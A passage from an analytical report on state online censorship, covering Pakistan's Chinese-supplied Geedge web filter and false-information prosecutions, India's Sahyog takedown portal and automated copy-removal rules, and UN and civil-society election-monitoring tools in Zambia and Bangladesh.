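Amnesty reports that the Geedge system can use NADRA, the national identity database, to show which phone and SIM card visited a site. According to Lantern's entries, four mobile operators, Jazz, Zong, Ufone and Telenor, supply login records that link each connection to a phone number, and the software's blocking rules can target particular subscribers. An official could therefore block one person's access to a site without affecting anyone else, and that person might mistake the block for a fault.

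The armed forces and the Inter-Services Intelligence agency use a separate Lawful Intercept Management System. Given a phone number, it can show the user's calls, text messages, location and the names of the sites they visit. PTA requires operators to ensure that up to 2 percent of their customers, or more than four million people, can be monitored this way at once. The German company Utimaco and Datafusion, from the United Arab Emirates, supplied most of the technology. Court records showed that the agencies had never obtained the warrants the law requires for stored information.

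A journalist told Amnesty that he came under heavy surveillance after publishing a story about corruption. Officials went to people he had spoken to, even on WhatsApp, and asked why he had called. He now goes months without speaking to his family. His account fits a system that records who contacted whom, which would not require breaking WhatsApp's encryption. But he could not know which system the officials had used, or whether they had used one.

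InterSecLab's list of functions, quoted by OSnews, also includes giving internet users reputation scores based on their online activity and infecting their devices with malware. Nobody has documented the use of either function against Pakistanis.

### The false-information offence

The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 (PECA) covers what people write online. In January 2025 parliament added section 26A, which makes it an offence to intentionally spread information that one knows, or has reason to believe, is false and likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of two million rupees (about $7,000), or both.

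Pakistan's law sets a looser standard for the accused's state of mind than Turkey's, which requires that a person act purely to cause anxiety, fear or panic. A prosecutor in Pakistan can argue that a ministry's denial gave a reporter reason to believe a story was false.

The National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA) enforces PECA (Journalism Pakistan, *What is the NCCIA and what powers does it have?*). In mid-2026 it opened a case against the journalist Razi Tahir, alleging that he had posted false information on X. A court gave him eight days' bail (Journalism Pakistan, *Journalist Razi Tahir gets bail in PECA case*), but he later lost it and was taken into custody (Journalism Pakistan, *Journalist Razi Tahir arrested in PECA-linked case*).

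On 18 November 2026 the agency arrested another journalist, Shahid Maitla, in Islamabad. Journalism Pakistan's *NCCIA arrests journalist Shahid Maitla in Islamabad* reported that the case had apparently been opened in Quetta, hundreds of kilometres away, and that the authorities had not disclosed the charges. He has since obtained bail. A case in a distant city is a considerable burden even for a defendant who wins, because the hearings and often the lawyer are there. Investigators can also seize a reporter's phones and computers, which cuts off access to notes and may expose sources.

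Not every PECA case concerns falsehood. Journalism Pakistan's *Rehan Tariq remanded in PECA case* describes a podcaster who spent six days in the agency's custody, accused of hurting religious sentiments and stoking sectarian tension. Counts of PECA cases against journalists therefore overstate the use of section 26A. Some cases involve people outside the press. The headline of Pakistan Press Foundation's *NCCIA arrests man for spreading misinformation about state institutions on social media* describes the offence in terms that could apply to almost any complaint about the army or the courts.

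Nothing in these reports suggests that the web filter helped to find anyone, and the journalists, like those in Turkey, were already publicly known. The filter's records would be more useful against an anonymous critic, but they would show only that a phone had connected to X at a certain time. X would still have to confirm who wrote the post.

### From Sandvine to Geedge

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
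| 2012 | Sandvine says it will not bid for Pakistan's national web filter |
| 2016–2017 | Trade records begin to show Sandvine equipment going to Pakistani companies |
| 2018 | PTA issues the first tender for the Web Monitoring System, and Pakistan installs a version based on Sandvine's technology |
| June 2019 | PTA orders telecommunications companies to deploy a Sandvine system |
| 2021 | Geedge wins a project in an unnamed South Asian country |
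| 2023 | Sandvine leaves Pakistan, and Geedge's system replaces its own |
| February 2024 | The United States puts Sandvine on the Entity List |
| October 2024 | The United States removes Sandvine from the list |

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* notes that Sandvine was one of five companies that said in 2012 they would not bid to supply a national web filter, and that people praised it for standing up for civic freedoms. Another Canadian company, Netsweeper, was soon involved instead. The bibliography of *The Anatomy of Web Censorship in Pakistan* (2013) lists both the government's tender for a filter and an analysis of Netsweeper's role in the country's censorship. By 2018 Sandvine had become a supplier. The American private equity firm Francisco Partners had bought it in the meantime, though some of the trade data may be older than the purchase.

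Amnesty identified the Sandvine shipments in commercial trade databases. The equipment went to at least three Pakistani companies with a history of government work, Inbox Technologies, SN Skies and A Hamson. The evidence for Geedge's role comes mainly from the leak. A status document dated 8 December 2023 lists Geedge's system at four points, including a submarine cable landing station and two telephone exchanges. PTA issued no public tender for the system.

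Sandvine's equipment remained in Pakistan after the company left. Early versions of the Geedge system ran partly on it, and A Hamson helped to deploy and maintain the new system. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) carried a response from AppLogic Networks, formerly Sandvine, which said that it did not know Geedge and that any hardware Geedge had reused was off-the-shelf equipment with no capability unique to Sandvine. That may well be true, but it also means that a departing vendor leaves behind general-purpose machines that its successor can use.

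| Supplier | Country | Part in the current filter |
|---|---|---|
| Geedge Networks | China | The firewall software |
| ELINC China, a state-owned company | China | Servers, shipped to the Pakistani firm ELC Solutions |
| Niagara Networks | United States | Hardware for tapping fibre-optic cables, kept from the first version |
| Thales | France | Software licensing |
| Sandvine | Canada | Hardware reused in the early stages |

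Niagara was the only other company to answer Amnesty's request for comment on the findings. It says it often does not know who its end customers are, according to Inkstick, an American security policy magazine.

Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, a leading figure in the Great Firewall's development, and Amnesty believes that Pakistan bought a commercial version of the Chinese system. The leaked code partly supports this. For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of the company's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, and found quirks that also appear in the Great Firewall. However, *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the gateway's behaviour matched only one of the three known systems that inject false responses to address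 lookups in China. Pakistan has probably bought a system related to the Great Firewall, but not all of it.

### Sandvine and the Entity List

In February 2024, the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List, which means exports to the company need licences that officials usually refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024) attributes the listing to the use of the company's products for mass web monitoring and censorship and for targeting human rights activists. The case concerned Egypt, where the government had used the products to block news sites.

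Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023, before the US listing, so the listing could not have been the reason. *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025) attributes the departure to pressure from US sanctions, while The Globe and Mail attributes it to growing scrutiny of Sandvine's work there. Executives may have feared a listing, but they were also under scrutiny from reporters and campaigners.

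The listing changed the company's business. Sandvine left several dozen countries and promised to concentrate on democracies, and the department removed it from the list on 21 October 2024, after less than eight months. Sandvine (2024) announced the same day that it was moving to selling only in democratic countries, with new owners and managers. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed the reforms as a sign that targeted sanctions and advocacy are effective, but warned against treating the case as a precedent for removing companies before anyone knows whether their promises will last.

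That caution is justified, because Sandvine's 2012 promise lasted only a few years. The word "democratic" is also vague unless the company says who decides which countries qualify, since the raters disagree about countries such as Thailand. Since its removal from the list, the company has changed its name to AppLogic Networks and denied any connection with Geedge. A published list of its customers would make it much easier to check whether it has kept its word.

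### What the pressure changed

Pakistan kept its filter despite the pressure, and the government seems to have replaced a Western supplier with a more capable Chinese one. Pakistan had 77 internet shutdowns between 2016 and 2024, 24 of them in 2024, the year after Sandvine left. Parliament added the false-information offence in January 2025.

Geedge may have won the work in Pakistan before Sandvine left. The Globe and Mail describes Geedge as stepping into a vacuum, but according to Lantern, the company's internal timeline lists a project won in a South Asian country in 2021, two years earlier. This is weak evidence, because the timeline does not name the country and two versions of it give different months. If the country was Pakistan, officials were already planning to replace Sandvine, and its departure only determined when they did so.

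Any gap in service was short. Geedge engineers were dealing with a fault at a Pakistani site by July 2023, and the system was at four locations by December. The funding was also modest. According to media reports cited by Amnesty, the government redirected five billion rupees (about $18 million, or roughly seven cents per person) from a technology research fund in November 2023.

There is still a reasonable case for making suppliers leave, because a government that loses one must find another, pay again, retrain staff and put up with new faults. Lantern's entries describe several faults in Geedge's system. When the two directions of a connection took different routes through the network, the filter's signal to end the connection failed. Some blocked pages opened in Chrome because the browser opened a second connection and waited 45 seconds or more before using it, while the filter stopped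 tracking idle connections after 10 seconds. When new connections arrived too quickly, the filter let some traffic through without inspecting it, which the engineers considered normal. Each fault let some people reach sites that the government had meant to block, at least until Geedge fixed it.

The Pakistani filter is also easier to study now that its code has leaked. Ablove and colleagues write that no commercial deep packet inspection code had ever leaked before, and developers of censorship-evading tools can now look for weaknesses in the software Pakistan runs. The leak is hard to count as a success of the pressure on Sandvine to leave, because nobody who applied that pressure planned it, and the next supplier's code might never leak.

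The change of suppliers also had drawbacks. Sandvine was exposed to outside pressure because it worked in a country with a free press, had customers who cared about its reputation and needed American components. Neither Geedge nor China's commerce ministry answered Amnesty's questions. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, has pointed out that buyers of Geedge's products can receive new features through software updates, so techniques that the company's engineers develop for Xinjiang could reach Pakistan without another purchase.

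A Western government might still be able to put pressure on Geedge through its French licensing component, made by Thales, but refusing new licences might slow new installations more than it would disable existing ones. According to Amnesty's slides, Geedge's machines cannot run without the component. But according to a leaked note quoted in Lantern (2026), a licence at the Pakistani site expired on 21 October 2023 and the system kept working. Geedge could also write its own licensing software, which is much easier than writing a firewall.

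The better evidence for delay comes from 2012, when five companies refused to bid for the filter. The first Web Monitoring System came six years later. The refusals don't fully explain that gap, since Netsweeper was working in Pakistan in the meantime and the government could always block a whole site, as it did with YouTube. But they came before anyone had installed equipment or a local contractor had learned to run it. When Sandvine left in 2023, both the equipment and a trained contractor were already there. Geedge's system was in place at four sites by 8 December 2023, two months before the election in which Pakistanis found the opposition's websites blocked.

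## India: takedown orders and automated removal by platforms

India's government can get posts removed without its own classifier or a national filter, because the law makes platforms remove them. Officials send Facebook, Instagram, X or YouTube the addresses of posts they consider unlawful, and a platform that does not remove them within three hours risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post. Since February 2026, the largest platforms have also had to use automated tools to find copies of these posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, about 130 times as many as in the previous six months, according to Vengattil and Kalra's *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (2026).

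The indices disagree about whether India is a democracy, and its courts have ruled both for and against the government on online speech. Some Indian authorities also want their own software. Convergence Now's *India Curbs “AI Content” Takedown Time to Three Hours* mentions that the cabinet of Karnataka, a southern state, allocated 670 million rupees to track fake news with AI. But the documented removals have gone through the platforms.

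### The fact-check unit

The government first tried to give itself the power to decide what was false by amending the Information Technology Rules in 2023. These rules set out what platforms must do to keep their immunity. The amendment provided for a Fact Check Unit under the central government that could declare online content about that government "fake, false or misleading" and so oblige platforms to take it down. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) expected the unit to consist entirely of government appointees. Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center also lets agencies judge claims about themselves, but its verdicts don't bind platforms.

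The comedian Kunal Kamra and the Editors Guild of India challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. Two judges disagreed in early 2024, and a third, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie against the government on 20 September. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that he found the rule disproportionate and unfair to online content compared with print. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, said that under the rule a newspaper could have printed a story that was illegal to post online. The court formally struck the rule down on 26 September, according to Outlook Business' *Bombay HC Calls IT Rules Amendment on Fake News Unconstitutional*.

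The government can still publish its own verdicts, and its Press Information Bureau runs a fact-check account on X, but it has lost the power to make platforms act on those verdicts. By then it had another way to get posts removed, which didn't require anyone to decide whether a claim was true.

### Two routes to removal

Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government order platforms to block content. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld the section because its grounds for blocking were narrow and it included procedural safeguards. Section 79 gives platforms immunity, known as safe harbour, but under section 79(3)(b) a platform can lose that immunity if it leaves content up after the government notifies it that the content is unlawful. In 2023 the government authorised many more agencies to send these notices. *India's Opposition Party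 Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) describes the result as a parallel system outside the safeguards that the Supreme Court relied on.

| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The IT and broadcasting ministries | Central and state agencies, including police |
| Grounds | Narrow, such as sovereignty and public order | Content unlawful under any Indian law |
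| Safeguards | Written reasons and a chance for the speaker to be heard | No independent review |
| Legal form | An order to block | A notice, which a platform ignores at the risk of its safe harbour |

In 2024 the home ministry launched Sahyog, a portal through which officials send requests under section 79(3)(b), including in bulk. According to the ministry's annual report, quoted by The Wire, 111,185 items had been blocked under that section by 31 March 2025. Sinha reports that agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, 82 percent of them from state authorities. Opposition parties govern some states, so Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party does not control everyone who uses the portal.

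Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, reports nearly 200,000 removal orders for the same months, compared with 2,300 in the year from October 2024. One order can cover several addresses, which may explain why this figure is lower than 298,000. The 2,300 must be a narrower count, because X alone reported more than 29,000 government requests in the first half of 2025.

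### X's challenge to Sahyog

X's March 2025 petition against the government in the Karnataka High Court, *X v. Union of India* (2025), attached three blocking orders that the railways ministry had issued in one month. Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) reports that many government orders have concerned content about particular ministries, including the railways. A ministry can therefore decide which posts about its own work are unlawful.

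X argued that section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its immunity and gives officials no power to order removals. To have a post blocked, X said, they must use section 69A and follow its procedure. Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected this argument on 24 September 2025 in a 351-page judgment, according to The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*. He called Sahyog "a beacon of cooperation between the citizen and the intermediary" and a means of fighting cybercrime, according to Business Standard's *X to challenge Karnataka HC order upholding Sahyog portal validity*.

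According to South First, he also held that X could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, because only Indian citizens have it. The notices go to the company, and the citizens who could invoke the right often never see them.

X appealed on 14 November (Plumber 2025, *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal*). To rebut the judge's view that it meant to defy Indian law, the company disclosed that it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 requests it received between January and June 2025, or 91.49 percent, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. So even the platform most willing to sue usually removed what officials wanted, though the nearly 2,500 requests it left unmet suggest that it still used some human judgement.

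No higher court has yet ruled on the portal. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court suspended X's appeal and three related cases, including one by Kamra, while it considered the government's request that it take over the cases, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The suspension does not stop the portal from operating. In September the Bombay High Court adjourned Kamra's petition without setting a new date, as Benwal (2026) reported in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*. Another court had meanwhile told X to join Sahyog, and X asked for that direction to be changed, according to Live Law's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

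### The rules of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 the government amended the Information Technology Rules again, effective 20 February. Platforms now have three hours instead of 36 to remove content that an authority or court has found unlawful. Aryan's *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline* reports a two-hour limit for intimate images published without consent. The amendments also require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, notes that their definition of synthetic content excludes plain text and routine editing.

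Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes a three-hour deadline for platforms to remove any unlawful content that the authorities flag. The deadline therefore applies both to a forged video of a minister and to a genuine one that a police officer considers defamatory. The state broadcaster's announcement, *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026), nevertheless presented it as a measure against deepfakes.

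A change to Rule 4(4) received less attention at first. Large platforms previously had to "endeavour" to use automated tools, but the rule now requires them to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed after a government notice. It also calls for "appropriate human oversight" and regular checks of the tools for accuracy and bias.

### Why a short deadline leads to over-removal

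A platform that receives a notice does not know for certain whether the post is unlawful. Let p be the probability that it is, L the cost to the platform of leaving an unlawful post up, and c the cost of removing a lawful one. The expected cost is p × L if the platform leaves the post up and (1 − p) × c if it removes it, so removal has the lower expected cost when p is greater than c ÷ (c + L).

Suppose that losing immunity would cost the platform a thousand times as much as annoying one user. The platform would then minimize its expected cost by removing any post with more than about a 0.1 percent (1 ÷ 1,001) chance of being unlawful, even if its lawyers are 99 percent sure that the post is lawful. A review is only worth paying for if it can make them almost completely certain, which is unlikely in three hours when the post is in Bengali or Tamil and the question is whether it defames a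 state minister.

The amendments increased the legal advantage to platforms of removing a post over keeping it up. The Indian law firm JSA (2026) explains that a platform keeps its safe harbour when it removes content in compliance with the rules, including with automated tools. The user who wrote the post bears nearly all of the harm from its removal. The model overstates the pressure on platforms in one respect, because a platform that refuses a notice does not automatically lose its immunity. A court would have to find that the post was unlawful. X refused thousands of requests under the old 36-hour limit and continued to operate.

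Large technology companies could afford enough trained reviewers to handle the volume of requests. The 298,000 addresses come to about 1,950 a day across all platforms. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, the work would take about 120 people on eight-hour shifts. But the average understates the difficulty of meeting deadlines, because requests surge after a protest and a notice can arrive in the middle of the night. Rob Sherman, a senior Meta privacy executive, said that "operationally, three hours is going to be really challenging", according to Inshorts' *Meta flags concerns in govt's 3-hr takedown mandate under IT Rules amendments*.

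Meta says in *Content Restrictions* that it usually checks a legal request against its own content standards and then considers local law, in line with its human rights commitments. In India, however, Iyer writes that Meta has reportedly connected its systems directly to Sahyog, so that they process requests without employee review. The Wire, citing The Hindu, reported that even when Meta comes to agree that a request was unlawful, it does not restore the posts itself but asks the government for an order to unblock them. Wrongly removed posts therefore stay down until the agency that requested their removal reverses its decision.

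A case from Goa suggests that officials need to provide little detail to get an account blocked. On 1 April the state's cybercrime police sent a one-page complaint about an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers. It accused the account of "objectionable/defaming content" about people such as the state's chief minister but did not identify any specific posts. The account is now blocked across India.

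A rushed platform may also fail to check who sent a notice. Two rights groups went to the Delhi High Court over takedown notices that X had apparently received from the Delhi police. X told the court that an impostor had sent them, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026). Nothing in the article suggests that the impostor used Sahyog, which should be harder to abuse this way because only authorised officials can use it.

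The deadline only partly explains over-removal. Pranesh Prakash, a co-founder of India's Centre for Internet and Society, pointed out that the centre found in 2012 that platforms tended to remove whatever anyone complained about. They had much longer to respond then, so a longer deadline alone would not make them careful.

### From one order to many copies

Most of the increase in Meta's restrictions came from the copying rule. The company restricted about 28,000 items in the first half of 2025, 41,357 in the second half and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Meta says that its systems were detecting "100% identical copies" and that the volume of legal requests did not cause the jump. Even if all 298,000 addresses that agencies sent between March and July had been on Meta's services, the company would have restricted about 18 items per address, though the two periods don't quite match.

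A program that looks for exact copies usually calculates a short fingerprint from each file and compares it with a list of fingerprints from removed files. It does not need to analyze what the file shows, and it rarely mistakes one file for another. But the same file can mean different things in different posts. A news site may reproduce a video to report on it, or a fact-checker may reproduce it to debunk it, and the program removes those copies too. Any error in the original order also spreads to every copy without a second official repeating it.

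Exact matching does not easily explain the hiding of posts alleged by the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party. The organisation's social media head, Manu Jain, sued Meta and two ministries in the Delhi High Court on 25 November. His petition says that Meta hid posts between 29 September and 23 November, including a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute to the father of Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader in parliament, and that the posts had only Gandhi's name or photograph in common.

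If so, the software must not require whole posts to match. It may match single images, so that an order against one post with a stock portrait of Gandhi removes every other post with the same portrait. Or officials may have asked for some of the posts to be removed individually. It is unclear from the notices which explanation is right, since they mention only "an automated system implemented pursuant to legal requirements" and no particular order. Meta has called the system an unprecedented technical effort that it is still refining, and it told Congress that it is neutral between parties and follows Indian law.

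### Who lost posts and accounts

The Cockroach Janta Party began as a satirical Instagram page in May 2026, after India's chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. It has 24.8 million followers, more than any political party in the country. After it led a protest on 20 July, Instagram temporarily blocked the account in India, citing a "legal request". The protests continued, and five days later the education minister, whose resignation the party was demanding, stepped down.

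On 10 October the party led a protest in Delhi against the chief election commissioner, and police detained thousands of people. The same day, the IT ministry sent Meta an advisory asking it to check that its recommendation algorithms did not expose users disproportionately to "a single or limited set of narratives". The next day Instagram restricted a video, viewed more than 11 million times, of a woman clinging to a pole as police tried to detain her. Iyer reports that SFLC.in had documented more than 200 removals connected with the protests by mid-October. The video appears to have shown a real event, so restricting it had little to do with misinformation.

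| Who | What the platform restricted | Stated source of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Satish Acharya, political cartoonist | Instagram account, September to October | Automated system |
| LiveLaw, legal news site | Instagram videos on Supreme Court proceedings, October | Automated system, according to its lawsuit |
| Environmental Reporting Collective, journalists | Instagram video on land set aside for a data centre | Government orders |
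| Prashanth Rangaswamy, film critic | Satirical post on X, late 2026 | The IT ministry |
| Raman Kumar, Instagram user | Video on quotas for women from marginalised castes and tribes | None given |

Sinha describes the first two cases, and RSF's *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram* describes the third. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, describes the last two and also reports 24 blocking orders connected with one bill on redrawing parliamentary constituencies. Rangaswamy was mocking the DMK, a Tamil party, not Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), so the ministry's requests are not limited to the BJP's critics.

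Two opposition parties complained in August about repeated removals, according to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site. Their statements are weak evidence of why the removals happened, since a party that loses a post has reason to blame its opponents. SFLC.in's records are more useful because the group says it verified each case, but a list of protest-related removals cannot be used to estimate what share of all removals is political.

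### The government's reasons

The Press Information Bureau says that most takedowns in the past two years have targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. A short deadline and automatic matching of copies are sensible for such material, because an abuse image is illegal wherever it appears and fraudsters can re-upload an advertisement minutes after a platform removes it. In Indonesia, the only country where Meta restricted more items than in India, over 20 million of the 20.6 million restrictions were for alleged breaches of gambling laws. A large number of automated removals therefore does not prove political censorship.

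SFLC.in found, however, that most of the content that platforms removed after the 2026 youth protests was political. Both accounts could be right. Suppose agencies send 100 orders, 90 against scam advertisements with five copies each and ten against political videos with 100 copies each. The software then removes 450 copies of the advertisements and 1,000 copies of the videos. Fraud accounts for 90 percent of the orders, but 69 percent of the removed copies are political. The real numbers could be very different, because some scams spread more widely than any satire. Separate counts of orders and copies by subject would show whether both accounts are right.

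Deepfakes are a real problem, and the government's concern about them goes beyond silencing critics. But politicians are already among the main beneficiaries of the removals. Meta reports on its *India* page that it restricted more than 22,000 items, apparently in the second half of 2025, under court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians. That would be more than half of its restrictions in the country for those six months. These orders did at least come from judges. Some of the items were presumably convincing forgeries and others obvious caricatures, but Meta does not say how many were of each kind.

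Officials have also noticed that automated systems make mistakes. In November the government urged Meta to have people review suspected deepfakes before removing them, according to Telangana Today. Human review would help, but the government's own deadline limits the time for it.

Over the summer Meta also briefly took down one of Modi's own videos, and a parliamentary committee warned that the company could lose its safe harbour if its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not apologise (Hindustan Times, *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row*, 2026). In the earlier calculation, c is close to zero for a cartoonist and very large for the prime minister. A platform that responds to these incentives would take great care not to wrongly remove the government's posts and very little care with anyone else's, even if it had no political preference.

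The Youth Congress has asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the copying rule, and LiveLaw has separately challenged its constitutionality. Meta opposed the Youth Congress petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027, shortly before state elections in which Facebook and Instagram will be central to campaigning.

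## Election-monitoring tools from the UN and civil society

The tools and removal systems in the five country cases serve governments, but journalists, universities and charities run similar software around elections, often in states with similar politics. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) supplies two of the best-known systems: iVerify, which helps people check individual claims, and eMonitor+, which tracks trends across large numbers of public posts. Build Up, a peacebuilding organisation, studies online conflict with its own tool, Phoenix.

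### How the tools work

During iVerify's 2021 pilot in Zambia, the public sent in stories through WhatsApp, SMS or the iVerify website. The software found others through CrowdTangle, Meta's service for following public posts, according to UNDP's *AI-powered fact-checking tool iVerify, piloted during Zambia election, shows global promise*. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024.

Staff using UNDP's iVerify tool first decide whether an item makes a checkable claim or only expresses an opinion. According to UNDP's *iVerify*, fact-checkers then go to the person who made the claim, followed by public data, outside experts and the authorities. Three reviewers check every story, and the website publishes a rating, such as "false" or "misleading", with the evidence for it. UNDP's policy is to assess a country first and to give the tool only to impartial and credible national organisations. A university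 runs it in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In Armenia, three media organisations launched a version shortly before the June 2026 election, according to EU4Armenia (2026).

AI does less of this work than UNDP's publicity suggests. Tsetsura and Adesina (2026), in *Comparing Fact-checking Efforts across Five Countries in Sub-Saharan Africa*, analysed 1,093 iVerify fact-checks that local teams had published by March 2025. People had done most of the analysis and evidence-gathering, and the fact-checks rarely mentioned AI. The study covered only published articles, so AI may have done more in choosing which claims to check.

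eMonitor+ is closer to the Thai Center's social listening. Its software collects public posts and sorts them by theme, such as hate speech or attacks on women candidates, and human monitors check a sample. UNDP's *eMonitor+*, on the tool's use in Mozambique, lists electoral bodies, human rights commissions and media organisations among those who receive the results.

| | iVerify | eMonitor+ | Phoenix in Bangladesh |
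|---|---|---|---|
| How items enter | Tips from the public and monitoring of public posts | Automated collection of public posts, plus citizens' reports | Collection by keyword and from chosen accounts |
| What the software does | Finds claims to check | Collects posts and sorts them by theme | Sorts posts by matching keywords |
| Who judges | Local fact-checkers | Human monitors, on a sample | Build Up's analysts |
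| What comes out | A public verdict on each claim | Trend reports and some fact-checks | Counts, leading accounts and sample posts |

### Zambia from 2021 to 2026

Zambia has used iVerify at two general elections under two governments. The Panos Institute Southern Africa, a regional media organisation, published its first fact-check on 20 July 2021, about three weeks before the vote. The opposition leader, Hakainde Hichilema, won the presidency and promised in his inaugural speech that "the media will be freed".

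Tsetsura and Adesina found 262 Zambian fact-checks, 162 of them on politics. Politicians and the government were the most common source of the claims. In Thailand and probably in Turkey, by contrast, false claims that suit the government rarely enter the official database. But the Zambian category combines ministers with opposition candidates, so it does not show how often Panos contradicted the government. The Zambian team cited evidence in 195 of its fact-checks, and some had no links or references. Across the five countries, fact-checkers relied heavily on official statements. iVerify fact-checkers can therefore repeat the official version, although they are not obliged to accept it.

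In April 2025 Hichilema signed the Cyber Crimes Act and the Cyber Security Act. Under the Cyber Crimes Act, false information that damages a person's reputation or exposes them to ridicule or embarrassment can bring two years in prison, according to CPJ's *Zambian lawyers fight for media freedom as journalists harassed ahead of election* (2026). Disclosing "critical information" without authority can bring 15 years, and the definition extends to public health and economic stability. The Cyber Security Act lets officers seize computers that they have reasonable grounds to believe hold information they want. Zambia's law association asked the courts to overturn key sections in July 2025, and the case was still pending at the election.

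Panos and UNDP relaunched the tool as iVerify Zambia 2.0 in February 2026. UNDP (2026) describes AI monitoring and early warnings, with people verifying the results, under a national coalition that includes government bodies. According to Youth Village Zambia's *Zambia Relaunches I-Verify 2.0 to Strengthen Fight Against Misinformation*, an information ministry official said at the launch that false claims, such as one about a cancelled election, could set off protests. A newsroom would check such a claim for accuracy, whether or not it was likely to cause protests.

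Police began using the cyber laws against Hichilema's opponents within weeks. On 2 March they arrested Fred M'membe, the leader of the Socialist Party, over remarks he had made, according to CIVICUS Monitor. On 19 March they charged Brian Mundubile, who became the main opposition candidate, with aiding hate speech, as Hivos reported. In July they detained McPherson Mukuka, a journalist at the state broadcaster, who had posted a recording of public servants reportedly discussing how to work with polling station staff on behalf of the president's campaign. Amnesty International's *Zambia* (2026) reports that he was accused of recording a private conversation without notice. Police also summoned Rodgers Mwimba of Millenium TV over a video of people dancing to an opposition campaign song. Neither journalist's case depended on whether the material was false, so the police would have had no use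 for a fact-checker's verdict.

The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) found Zambia's August election competitive but unfair, which fits the definition of a hybrid regime. The state broadcaster's main television channel gave Mundubile 0.1 percent of its election news coverage. Most arrests for online speech arose from criticism of the president, and the Zambia Cyber Security Agency, whose leadership the president appoints, supported police investigations of such cases. The observers called iVerify "consistent and professional" in debunking false claims, though they thought the wider coalition had not fully met its objectives. In November the government rejected the mission's final report as flawed, but Kunda's *EU polls report flawed* (2026) describes a dispute over electoral reforms and Zambia's democratic record, not over fact-checking.

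iVerify had less influence than either its supporters or a censor might want. It debunked a fabricated video of the electoral commission's chairperson under arrest. But Sikananu, in *When the Fakes Borrow the Trust*, points out that the most consequential rumours circulated in WhatsApp groups, where fact-checkers could neither see them nor reply. This also protects users, because a tool that cannot read private groups cannot report on their members.

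### Phoenix before Bangladesh's election

Build Up used Phoenix to study Bangladeshi social media from August to October 2025, before the February 2026 election, while state agencies ran their own monitoring. The British government paid for the work, and its foreign office was consulted on the research questions. Cheboi, Ferdous and Grazier report in *Understanding Harmful Digital Narratives and Behaviors Ahead of the 2026 Bangladesh Elections* that the team collected about 199,000 public items from Facebook, TikTok and X. The team searched for election terms, slogans and politicians' names in Bangla and English, and followed a list of parties, news outlets, journalists and officials.

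The software classified 71,200 of these items with fixed keyword rules, a much simpler method than a language model. A post could get more than one label.

| Label | Posts |
|---|---|
| Elections | 35,300 |
| Human rights, justice and accountability | 10,900 |
| Hate speech | 8,130 |
| Foreign interference | 3,140 |
| Incitement to violence | 2,460 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2,230 |

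The figures in this preliminary analysis do not fit together well. The counts for the six labels add up to about 62,200, so at least 9,000 of the classified posts have none of them. The count for hate speech is 8,130 at first but 3,360 in a later passage. The team acknowledges that the keyword rules also flagged people who quoted a slur to condemn it.

The findings are still useful. Some widely seen posts urged supporters to chase and beat members of the Awami League, and at least one called for extrajudicial killing. Much of the material blaming foreign powers for the 2024 uprising came from X accounts based in India. About 7,700 posts calling for calm drew roughly 123 million likes, nearly four times as many as the 5,410 posts attacking the interim government's legitimacy received.

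The team classed those attacks on the government's legitimacy as a "harmful narrative". It meant to count as misinformation only claims it could verify as false or baseless, but its example is a post by Sheikh Hasina's son that called Bangladesh under the interim government a dictatorship where ordinary citizens "live in terror". The post may be wildly exaggerated, but it is mostly opinion, which iVerify's rules would exclude. The team had no stake in the government's survival, yet its classification suited the government. At the time, security forces were arresting people for perceived support of the Awami League.

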